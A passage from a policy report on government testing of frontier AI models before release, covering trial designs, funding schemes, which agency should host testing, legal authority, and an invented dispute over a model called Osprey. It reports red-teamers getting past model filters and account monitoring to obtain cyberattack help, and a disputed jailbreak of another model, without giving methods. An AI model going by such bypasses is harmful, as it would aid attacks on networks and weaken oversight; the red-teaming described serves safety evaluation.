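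A trial among possible victims would be faster. When a test-bed found a new hacking ability, it could offer organisations such as hospitals and water companies early access to the model and help finding their weak points. Staff couldn't help everyone at once, so a lottery would decide who went first, and the rest would get the same help six months later. Researchers who didn't know which group an organisation was in would count serious break-ins using insurance claims, official reports and a survey. If 5% of organisations normally had a serious break-in over six months and the help reduced this to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 organisations in each group.

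Criminals might respond by attacking the organisations still waiting for help, which would make the help look more effective than it was. To detect this, the researchers could help most organisations in some industries and only a few in others. If unhelped organisations suffered more break-ins in the industries where most had received help, some of the attacks had probably shifted to them.

That trial would measure the value of warnings but not of fixes. To measure the value of fixes, a developer could repair less serious flaws in random order, since it can't repair them all on the same day, and compare how many accounts obtained forbidden help through repaired flaws and through unrepaired ones. To connect this to harm, police and incident investigators would need to record which model an attacker had used, including open models, and the developer would have to let independent researchers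 match those records with its logs.

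## Who pays for the facility

A test-bed has to pay its staff even when no developer has submitted a model. Whoever supplies the money can influence the testers, and that influence is strongest when the funder sees the results before deciding how much to pay. Both a developer that hires its own evaluator and a legislature that votes on the budget each year are in this position.

### The sums on the table

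In the United States, Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation permits a certain level of spending, and an appropriation provides the money. The appropriation can be far smaller than the authorisation or never come.

| Scheme | Amount | Status | What the money would cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated | CAISI's part of NIST's AI work |
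| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | House committee proposal | Research, standards, testing and grants for chip security |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft | All of CAISI's work, including licensing auditors |
| Department of Energy AI Act | $2.4 billion a year for five years | Defunct | A large research programme that included risk testing |
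| S. 2938 | No new money | Pending | – |
| Executive Order 14409 | No new money | In force | – |
| UK AISI | About £80 million a year | Current funding | All of the institute's work |

CAISI's funding is small. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget* puts it at $10 million for fiscal 2026, though Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's explanatory statement as saying "up to" that amount. The same statement sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, so CAISI may be able to draw on staff elsewhere in NIST.

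Congress hasn't settled CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed up to $15 million, some of it for grants to make AI chips more secure and verify their location. The same proposal would cut NIST's total budget by about 30%. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Commerce Department bill on 12 November. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes $15 million as CAISI's "current" appropriation, but that figure matches the House proposal for 2027, not the 2026 law.

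The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft is an authorisation, so CAISI would still need an appropriation if the bill passed. The same is true of the money in a separate bill to put CAISI into law, which a House committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican who supports the draft, has been working separately to secure more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

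The U.S. Senate's Department of Energy AI Act would have authorised by far the largest sum, but testing might have received little of it. The Act would have given at least eight research centres $30 million or more a year each, and education and training at least $240 million a year. The risk programme had no guaranteed share and would have had to share the rest with supercomputers, data sets and new AI models.

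UK AISI's budget of £80 million is about $104 million at $1.30 to the pound, roughly ten times CAISI's. Metreweli, the head of MI6, contrasted it with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide, Business Quarter reported. That ratio, about £1 to £25,000, is a poor guide to what the institute needs, because much of the £2 trillion pays for data centres and the cost of testing a model doesn't rise in step with them. A closer comparison is the evaluation capacity that Anthropic and Accenture plan to build. Together they have committed at least $400 million a year, four times what the draft would authorise for CAISI.

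### Why staff and secure sites can cost more than chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test-bed employs 120 people at an average of $400,000 a year each, including benefits and office space. Its staff would cost $48 million a year. Renting the 1,280 chips estimated earlier would cost about $34 million for a full year, and much less if the facility rented most of them only during tests. At the same cost per person, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for chips.

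The salary assumption is high for a government. The General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, stops just below $200,000, while experienced researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. The draft would let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the scale allows, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. CAISI would also need a budget that covers the higher salaries. Khan points out in a commentary on the OpenAI blueprint that special hiring powers like those OpenAI proposes would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap.

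Building a good test can cost far more than running it. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price. If ten specialists, each costing $400,000 a year, worked full-time for the five months it took to build the range, their time cost about $1.7 million.

Test-writing also gets more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang argue that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the frontier models' ability, and that the cost of writing one rises at an increasing rate with difficulty because fewer people can do it. If the cost grew with the square of difficulty, doubling the difficulty would quadruple the cost, and a fixed budget would buy a quarter as many useful questions. Their evidence on pay for such experts comes from micro1, a company that supplies them, so it may not represent the whole market. The argument is plausible for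 written questions but weaker for tests that a computer can generate and mark, such as many coding tasks.

A secure site costs money even when no test is running. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five full-time guards. Staff need background checks, and inspectors have to approve the rooms and the network. The agency can't easily lend chips on a classified network to ordinary customers between tests, so it may have to buy machines that sit idle for much of the year, whereas an unclassified test-bed can rent machines by the hour.

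### Yearly appropriations

With a yearly appropriation, taxpayers pay for reviews and developers pay nothing. No developer can directly reward a lenient tester with a bigger budget, but developers can lobby the legislators who write the agency's budget and the administration that requests it. The agency has to please both, so a tester might hesitate to criticise a model that the administration was promoting. Public money doesn't guarantee independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI's staff, under the centre's new name, were informally reporting to a White House office.

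The money may also come late. At the end of November 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Congress had not finished the 12 annual spending bills and that a stopgap would run out on 11 December. Another stopgap looked most likely, and the White House had reportedly suggested one lasting until 31 March. Stopgaps generally keep agencies at their existing funding unless Congress makes an exception, so CAISI could wait half the fiscal year for an increase that both parties supported.

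If Congress passes no funding bill, funding lapses and most of an agency's staff may have to stop work. The lapse that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day review in the executive order. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model untested if the deadline passed during a shutdown. If the law required approval before release, the developer would have to wait until Congress restored funding.

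Congress could avoid both outcomes by giving the test-bed money that it can spend over more than one year. Congress already does this for other parts of the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for 2027 would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and keep $102 million of that available until September 2028. A reserve covering a few months of salaries would probably be enough to finish reviews already under way.

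### Fees for each review

A user fee makes the developer pay for its own review, but the money doesn't automatically go to the tester. US law normally requires officials to hand fees to the Treasury, so Congress has to let an agency keep them. The Senate draft would let the International Trade Administration keep $12 million in fees. The House Appropriations Committee would make a much larger sum, $5.16 billion for 2027, available to the Patent and Trademark Office, which is also part of the Commerce Department. All of that money would come from fees, but the office still needs Congress's permission to spend what it collects.

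Fee notices and regulations from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) show that each agency charges companies differently.

| | FDA: new drugs | NRC: reactors | EPA: new vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge for a review | About $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, fiscal 2026 | $318 for each hour of staff time, fiscal 2025 | $33,883 for a certificate covering similar cars, under a 2004 rule that allows yearly adjustment |
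| Continuing charge | About $442,000 a year for an approved product | More than $5 million a year for an operating power reactor | None |
| Relief | A small company's first application can be free | Less than half the hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactors | 1% of the vehicles' projected retail value, if that is lower |

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies in return for commitments to review their drugs faster. For new drugs, the FDA now aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six, counting from the end of a 60-day filing period. If it misses a target, the drug stays off the market. Researchers have disputed whether the deadlines affected safety.

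The FDA negotiates its review-time targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years. Companies therefore help decide how their reviewer will measure success, and they care a great deal about speed. A test-bed could avoid some of this pressure for speed if Congress set the deadlines itself and required the agency to report missed dangers as prominently as late reviews.

Congress also tried to stop drug fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect the fees only if its ordinary appropriations stay above a 1997 baseline, adjusted for inflation. A similar rule for CAISI would need a higher baseline than its present $10 million, or the public contribution could remain tiny.

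Hourly billing like the NRC's would suit AI reviews of very different lengths. At the NRC's rate of $318 an hour, a review that took 20 people 160 hours each would cost about $1 million. But the first company with an unfamiliar design pays for the reviewers to learn about it, and later applicants benefit. The NRC has a set amount to recover each year, so when it bills more hours, it collects less through annual fees. The agency as a whole therefore doesn't gain by working slowly, although the applicant still pays more.

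The EPA's rule lowers fees for small manufacturers. A company that expects to sell 20 cars at $60,000 each could pay $12,000. But the fees go into a special Treasury fund, and the EPA can't spend them until Congress appropriates the money. If an AI fee had the same restriction, developers could pay for reviews that the agency lacked the staff to do.

The most worrying kind of fee depends on the result. The patent office charges renewal fees, which it can collect only on patents it has granted. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman reported in 2013 that, after the office came to rely on fees, it seemed to favour the kinds of patents that would bring in the most money. A test-bed should therefore charge on submission and keep the fee whatever the result. This removes the reward for passing a particular model, but the test-bed would still have a reason to keep regular customers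 happy, especially if developers can choose a rival tester.

### Sharing $100 million among developers

Suppose a test-bed costs $100 million a year, reviews 20 models from five developers, and recovers the whole cost from them. It could charge $5 million per review, or charge each developer $20 million a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the Great American AI Act draft's threshold for a large developer, $20 million is 4% of revenue. For the industry as a whole, the cost is very small. The full $100 million would be 0.1% of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put at $100 billion by July.

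The five developers in the table are invented. The percentages show each charge as a share of revenue.

| Developer's revenue | Reviews a year | $5 million a review | Equal shares | Shares based on revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 billion | 7 | $35 million (0.07%) | $20 million (0.04%) | $50 million (0.1%) |
| $40 billion | 6 | $30 million (0.08%) | $20 million (0.05%) | $40 million (0.1%) |
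| $8 billion | 4 | $20 million (0.25%) | $20 million (0.25%) | $8 million (0.1%) |
| $1.5 billion | 2 | $10 million (0.67%) | $20 million (1.3%) | $1.5 million (0.1%) |
| $0.5 billion | 1 | $5 million (1%) | $20 million (4%) | $0.5 million (0.1%) |

Splitting the bill equally is the worst choice for competition, because the smallest company would pay a hundred times the percentage of its revenue that the largest would. Khan compares testing and audit requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up meets as it reaches the frontier, and notes that the effect depends on who pays. A company with no revenue yet would struggle to pay even one $5 million fee, so a flat charge would need to exempt such companies or let them pay later.

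Charging by the review could also leave the facility short of money, because most of its costs don't depend on how many models arrive. If fixed costs are $80 million a year and each review adds $1 million, a fee of $5 million per review would cover the cost of 20 reviews. In a year with only 12 submissions, the facility would collect $60 million but spend $92 million. Managers would then have a reason to want the law to cover more models, whether or not they were dangerous. Developers would have a reason to combine several updates into one submission to save money.

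An annual levy on large developers, due whether or not they submit a model, gives the facility a steadier income than charging for each review. The FDA combines the two approaches. Application fees supply a fifth of its target revenue from prescription drug fees, and annual product fees supply the rest. Copying that split would reduce the charge for an AI review to $1 million and leave $80 million to raise through the levy.

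Basing the levy on revenue protects small companies but makes the tester depend heavily on large ones. In the example, two developers supply 90% of the budget. If the largest moved abroad or persuaded Congress to exempt it, the others would have to pay twice as much to fill the gap.

The law should also fix the testing agency's total budget and use companies' revenue only to divide that amount among them. If the levy were instead 0.1% of revenue, blocking a model that would earn $10 billion a year would cost the agency $10 million a year, much as refusing a patent costs the patent office its renewal fees. A fixed total removes that conflict of interest and stops the agency's budget from growing automatically with AI sales.

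Revenue is only a rough guide to risk. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn little from it, even though releasing weights is harder to reverse than offering a paid service. Large technology companies can also dispute how much of their income comes from AI. A minimum charge for each covered model would partly address these problems, if small firms and university laboratories could get it waived.

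### Pooled funds and donated computing

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and independent trustees would choose the testers. This mainly addresses a problem in private evaluation, where a company usually picks and pays its own evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators for this reason. A government facility could draw on a similar fund.

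Pooling contributions reduces each company's leverage but doesn't remove it. A developer that hires a tester directly may supply all the money for the job. If five developers contribute equally to a fund, one that dislikes a finding can threaten to withdraw only a fifth of the budget. However, all five might object to the same finding, such as research showing that a widely used type of filter doesn't work. It would help if companies committed their contributions several years in advance, and if the fund chose evaluators by lottery from a qualified list.

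Voluntary funds have also been small. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million, about a tenth of one year's spending in the cost-sharing example. Congress has required companies to pay for oversight before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, and it requires those companies to contribute to its funding according to their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, so the companies don't decide how much the inspectors can spend.

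Developers could also donate computing. They already give free access to their models for many outside tests. This arrangement is convenient, and the developer's machines already run the model well. Computing is a minor part of the cost, though, so someone else would still have to pay for the rest, which is harder to fund.

Donated computing could also distort results in a way that a cash payment wouldn't. The developer might limit the number of tokens or provide slow machines, which could make the model look less capable than it is. A test-bed that accepts donated computing should agree on the amount before testing starts and have enough money of its own to continue if the developer stops helping. The reserve needed to rent a few hundred chips would be fairly small.

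### Borrowing public supercomputers

Using a government's existing supercomputers saves money at first, but it leaves less computing for other users. If a test-bed took 1,280 of Isambard-AI's chips, scientists would lose nearly a quarter of the machine for as long as the tests lasted. That loss wouldn't appear in the test-bed's budget, so officials could use more computing than they would be willing to pay for.

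The Great American AI Act draft sensibly proposes that national laboratories charge for the resources they provide to its testbed programme, unless the commerce secretary waives the charge. Testers would then have to compare a laboratory's price with a commercial cloud's. A waiver would make sense in an emergency, but routine waivers would take money from the laboratory's other work.

The laboratories may also have reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to collaborate on AI for science. A laboratory director who wanted early access to a company's next model might be reluctant to host a test that delayed it. The test-bed could reduce this problem by renting the machine and using its own staff, so the laboratory would have no part in judging the model.

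### Whether taxpayers or developers should pay

Much of the benefit of testing goes to people who never buy the model. If testers find that Osprey can break into hospital networks, hospitals can prepare whether or not they are customers, and other laboratories can reuse the test. Esposito and Zhang therefore call for sustained public or quasi-public investment. A facility costing $100 million a year would also cost only about 30 cents per American annually.

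Although the facility would benefit the public, a compulsory levy on developers could raise the same sum as taxpayer funding, and developers couldn't withdraw the money after a bad result. It seems fair that they should pay to have the risk examined, since they create it and earn the profits, while taxpayers already pay many of the costs when a cyberattack closes a hospital.

The fees discussed here are too small to do much to encourage safer models, although people who favour charging developers sometimes cite this as a benefit. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have little reason to redesign a model to avoid a $5 million review, and it would owe the same fee for a harmless one. A review that took longer for dangerous models would have more effect, because a month's delay could cost such a company far more than the fee. The case for a levy therefore has to rest mainly on fairness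 and reliable income.

The strongest argument against having developers fund the facility is that they would come to see themselves as customers. They would ask for faster reviews and a say in the budget, as drug companies have done, and their requests would often be reasonable. Hospitals and other possible victims would have no comparable place in the negotiations. Public funding would weaken the developers' claim to special treatment, but it would not reduce their ability to lobby.

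One compromise is for developers to pay a levy to the Treasury and for Congress to appropriate a fixed sum several years ahead. Developers would bear the cost, but none could change the tester's budget after seeing a result. Congress could still keep the levy and underfund the facility, as it can with the EPA's fund. The law could instead let the agency spend the levy, up to a ceiling, without yearly approval from Congress. That would protect the testers better, but legislators may not want to give up yearly control of an agency that can delay or block a major product.

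A levy or fee also can't easily pay for a facility that doesn't exist yet. Congress would have to provide the initial money for staff, tests and secure rooms, perhaps as a loan repaid from later levies. This money is especially important under OpenAI's blueprint, because compulsory testing would begin only once CAISI had enough capacity, so CAISI couldn't use fees from compulsory reviews to build that capacity.

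## Deciding who runs the facility and who can overrule it

Steady funding protects testers from developers more than it protects them from their own government. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he used to work. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. By October it was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information.

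Some people welcome the closer ties because they could bring the centre more attention and money. But a tester who works closely with the president's advisers may find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

### Five possible hosts

| Host | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Conflicting mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
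| CAISI | Strong on AI, but few staff | Limited access to classified computing | Answers to the commerce secretary and, informally, the White House | Its department promotes American business |
| An Energy Department laboratory | Nuclear weapons and large computers | Strong | Depends on the department for money | Develops AI with the companies it would test |
| NSA | Hacking and code-breaking | Very strong, which also makes mistakes hard to see | Part of the Defense Department | Uses hacking tools against foreign targets |
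| A federally funded research centre | Varies; several have long experience in cybersecurity | Strong at the defence centres | Takes no money from developers, but depends on its sponsor | Its sponsor may want to use the models |
| A new regulator | None at first | Would have to be built up | Depends on the law that creates it | Few at first |

CAISI is the obvious candidate to run the facility, because it already tests these models and has some of the best technical staff in Washington. But Transformer found that developers' reports on their mid-2026 models credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. NIST also describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an awkward role for an office that might have to stop a launch. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. The Federation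 of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes keeping it at Commerce and giving it its own high-security computers.

The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but it has no special knowledge of biology. It also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Osprey discovered an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, the NSA's defensive staff would want the maker to fix it, while its spies might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wants access to far more than a few dangerous models.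 Foreign developers could also hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out.

A federally funded research centre is an organisation that a university, nonprofit or company runs for the government under a contract restricting its outside work. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories already have this status, so choosing between such a centre and an Energy laboratory is partly a choice of which agency sponsors it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre under Commerce. The centre could probably pay its staff more than the civil service does.

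A new regulator could have safety as its only mission. But Congress would have to create it, and it would compete with CAISI for the same few experts. Fixed terms might not protect its leaders, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing agency heads.

The host could share the work with other agencies. CAISI could run most tests, a Department of Energy laboratory could run those related to nuclear weapons, and the NSA could supply questions about hacking without deciding what happens to the model. Developers would then have to deal with three bodies, so one body should be responsible for the schedule and the final report.

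### Separating four jobs

Any testing scheme involves four jobs:

1. writing the test and setting the threshold;
2. running the test;
3. deciding what the result means for the model;
4. hearing appeals.

If one office writes the tests, interprets the results and decides whether a model can be released, nobody is well placed to notice its mistakes. The people who wrote a test may be slow to admit that it measures the wrong thing, and an official who has already decided to hold a model back may read an unclear result as a bad one.

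Executive Order 14409 only slightly separates responsibility for the benchmark, the test and the final determination. It assigns the benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The NSA director makes the final determination after consulting others. The order doesn't clearly assign anyone to run the test, and it provides no appeal. It also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

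The phrase "such a determination" in the sentence about the NSA director is also ambiguous. The previous sentence directs the agencies to "determine the threshold", so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The usual reading is that the director decides which models are covered.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The NSA might mistakenly delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Liu also thinks developers have less reason to volunteer when they can't check that the NSA treats every company alike.

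Liu proposes that defence research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, run the tests. The agencies would still write the benchmark. The developer would give the centre access to its model, and the centre would report whether the model exceeded each threshold, fell short of it or was "undetermined". The NSA director would then decide. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations annually. After the first year, each evaluation would cost about $0.7–3.3 million.

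This would create a record that the director would have to explain away to ignore. The "undetermined" category is useful because testers under pressure might otherwise force a puzzling result into another category. But the proposal only partly answers Liu's own objection. The NSA would still help write the standard and make the final decision, and nobody would hear appeals. The centres also get their money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and Liu concedes that they aren't perfectly insulated.

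Khan raises the same issue in a commentary on the OpenAI blueprint, and doubts that outside assessors are needed when there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and would not be paid by the companies they assess. That is a good argument against private assessors, but a weaker one against Liu's assessors, who wouldn't take developers' money either.

All of this matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a wrong decision can only lead the government to ask for early access it doesn't need, or fail to ask for access it does need. If the same decision could block a release, an appeal would be essential.

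### Why officials want to keep the process closed

A published hacking benchmark would reveal to foreign spies which attacks the American government can detect and, by omission, which it can't. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants this point while criticising the order. An announcement that one company's unreleased model had far exceeded the threshold would also show thieves whose weights to steal.

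None of this requires hiding how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took, or what kinds of ability it considers too dangerous. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. An annual audit by staff from that office with security clearances would reveal few secrets and could check whether similar models were treated similarly.

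Secrecy also makes appeals harder. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but a developer can't easily answer evidence that its lawyers haven't seen. The agency could give the developer an unclassified summary and let a lawyer with a security clearance read the rest. It would need to arrange that clearance long before any dispute, because background checks can take months.

### Safeguards against misuse

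The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows what can happen without such a procedure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

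Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further motive, which Anthropic said the White House had not raised in their talks. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence. Chatham House reports that Commerce let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 before lifting the controls. Outsiders still can't tell whether the government overreacted, because no neutral body published a finding on how serious the weakness was.

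Two days before the order arrived, Anthropic published a list of possible limits on an agency that can block models. Each limit would make the agency slower or weaker.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency can act only on listed violations | Blocking a model because of a hunch or a grudge | Force: officials can't act on an intelligence warning that no evaluation has confirmed |
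| Models of equal ability face the same standard | Favouritism | Speed: officials may have to test a rival's model before acting |
| The agency must ask a court to impose a remedy | Officials judging their own case | Speed: the model may be on sale for months before a ruling |
| In an emergency, a temporary order takes effect at once and lapses unless a court upholds it | Harm during the lawsuit | Some of the protection that courts provide, since a developer can win and still lose its launch date |
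| Courts hear the developer's challenge quickly | A delay that does its damage before the ruling | Accuracy: the judge has less time to understand the evidence |
| The evaluator publishes a review, with limited redactions | Hidden leniency or hostility | Some speed, and a risk of helping attackers |

Most of these limits would also protect Anthropic's competitors. The restriction to listed violations would have to allow for findings by the government's own testers. A reasonable version would require a written finding from the test team that the deciding official couldn't alter.

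The movement of staff between developers and the government is a harder problem, and Khan considers it close to unavoidable, given where the expertise is. Federal criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. It also permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government in a specific matter they worked on. But it generally doesn't stop a tester from reviewing a company's model and joining that company the next month, so a tester might go easy on a future employer.

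A ban on joining any developer for a year after leaving would reduce that temptation, but it could deter the people the facility most needs. If a tester could earn $800,000 at a developer and only $200,000 elsewhere, the ban would cost them $600,000. The ban could instead cover only companies whose models the tester had reviewed in the past year. New staff should sell their shares in developers and stay away from their former employer's models for a period. With five developers, a tester excluded from one could still work on the other four, though the facility would have trouble testing a company's models if half its staff had come from that company.

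Companies can also influence the tests without hiring anyone. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its methods with developers, and Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Khan would accept industry's advice but have the agency publish its methods, get independent scientists to check them and keep the final say. US law normally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, consider public comments and explain its choices. That can take a year or more, so a testing law should set the procedure and the kinds of danger to test for, and let the agency update individual questions without a new rule.

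### What US law allows

A president can use an executive order to tell agencies to build tests, share secrets and offer developers a voluntary review. But the president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to make a private company submit a model. The Supreme Court applied that principle in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety test results. It didn't require government approval before release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

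Export controls are the most forceful existing power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain activities, as Just Security explains. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the June order plausible but uncertain. Model weights fairly clearly count as technology the government can control. But when a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights never leave the developer's servers, and the law has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access. Officials might argue that the model's answers are controlled technology, but that would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreign user.

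A Harvard Law Review essay reports that Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and that Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. Because export law can't easily keep a model from American customers, a general release condition would almost certainly need a new statute.

A rule against publishing weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment. EFF, a digital-rights group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and argues that limits on AI models raise the same concerns. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no one can read a trillion numbers as an explanation of anything, although researchers do study them and a model can produce speech once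 someone runs it. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, it could still uphold a narrow restriction aimed at what the model can do.

Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly or go to court, to bear the burden of proof, and to allow a prompt ruling by a judge. If courts applied these requirements to the release of model weights, an agency that could extend its review indefinitely would probably lose. Anthropic's combination of court enforcement and short temporary orders would stand a better chance. The argument against requiring permission is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because limiting sales of the service looks more like ordinary product regulation.

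**Trade secrets.** Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison, and agencies can withhold them from public records requests. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses or uses them. But a company that submits data knowing the law permits disclosure has a much weaker claim. A developer's protection therefore depends heavily on the testing law in force when it hands over its model.

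Compensation can't retrieve stolen weights, and a ban on disclosure doesn't necessarily stop the government from using a model for its own purposes. The executive order calls for limits on both use and disclosure, but Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details had yet to be negotiated. A compulsory scheme should limit use to testing and require the facility to delete the weights by a fixed date. If the NSA wanted to use Osprey in its operations, it would then have to buy access like any other customer.

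### A dispute with five days left

Suppose a law requires a 30-day government review and includes Anthropic's safeguards. The agency can act only on a written finding from its test team and must go to court for a lasting order, but in an emergency it can restrict a model for 14 days. The developer of a model called Osprey plans to launch it on day 30. The numbers that follow are invented.

On day 25 the testers report that Osprey, with its safeguards off, took over a well-defended test network in nine of ten attempts. With the safeguards on, a red team got past the filters after 11 hours. The developer accepts both results but says they don't reflect ordinary use, because the testers had a special account and the company's monitoring would have banned a real customer much sooner.

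The two sides now disagree about one fact, which they can test. On day 26 they agree on a trial in which new red-teamers will open eight ordinary accounts, with monitoring on, and have 48 hours to obtain a working attack. They also define success in advance, so that neither side can change the definition after seeing the result. By the end of day 28, the company has banned six of the accounts, but the red-teamers have succeeded with two.

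The developer says that its monitoring stopped 75% of attackers. The testers reply that a criminal can open more than one account. With ten independent accounts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%.

Eight accounts are a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. Even at 3%, an attacker using ten accounts would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. The testers include this range in their written finding and conclude that Osprey poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards on.

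On day 29 an official who took no part in the tests hears from both sides. The developer points out that a rival's model is already on sale and can also break into networks. This is a fair objection under the equal-treatment rule, so the official asks for the rival's results on the same network. The rival's model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which supports treating the two models differently. If it had succeeded in nine, the official would have had to investigate the rival as well or explain why the rival's safeguards were better.

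The official could let the launch go ahead, ask the developer to accept limits or issue an emergency order. The developer refuses to limit the launch because it has promised Osprey to thousands of customers. On day 30 the official issues an emergency order restricting Osprey to organisations whose identity the company has checked, and asks a court to extend it. Hospitals and banks can start using Osprey to find their own weaknesses, but anonymous customers have to wait.

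The court hears the case on day 37. Some of the evidence concerns a classified flaw. The judge reads that evidence in private, and the developer's lawyer, who has a security clearance, can dispute it. The judge considers whether the evidence supports the written finding, whether the agency applied the same standard to the rival, and whether a milder restriction would work, but doesn't try to decide whether Osprey is safe. The judge upholds the order, which stays in force until the developer passes a new test.

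Meanwhile, the developer has begun requiring proof of identity for cybersecurity work. This makes it much harder to open ten accounts, because each new one requires another false identity. On day 42 a fresh red team fails to obtain an attack with any of 40 accounts, which puts the success rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. The agency lifts the restriction the next day, so most customers get Osprey 13 days late. If the judge had ruled for the developer on day 37, customers would have waited a week, and the developer would have had no compensation unless the law provided it.

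The same dispute would go differently if the developer planned to publish Osprey's weights. Monitoring and identity checks would be irrelevant, and the official couldn't offer a launch limited to trusted organisations without risking a leak. The judge would have to decide whether to block publication altogether, knowing that a later ruling could end a mistaken delay but couldn't recall copies of the weights.

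## What testing before sale has achieved in other industries

Some industries have tested products before sale for decades, long enough for researchers to track deaths, injuries and pollution after testing began. The five cases here differ in who runs the tests and whether a bad result can stop a sale.

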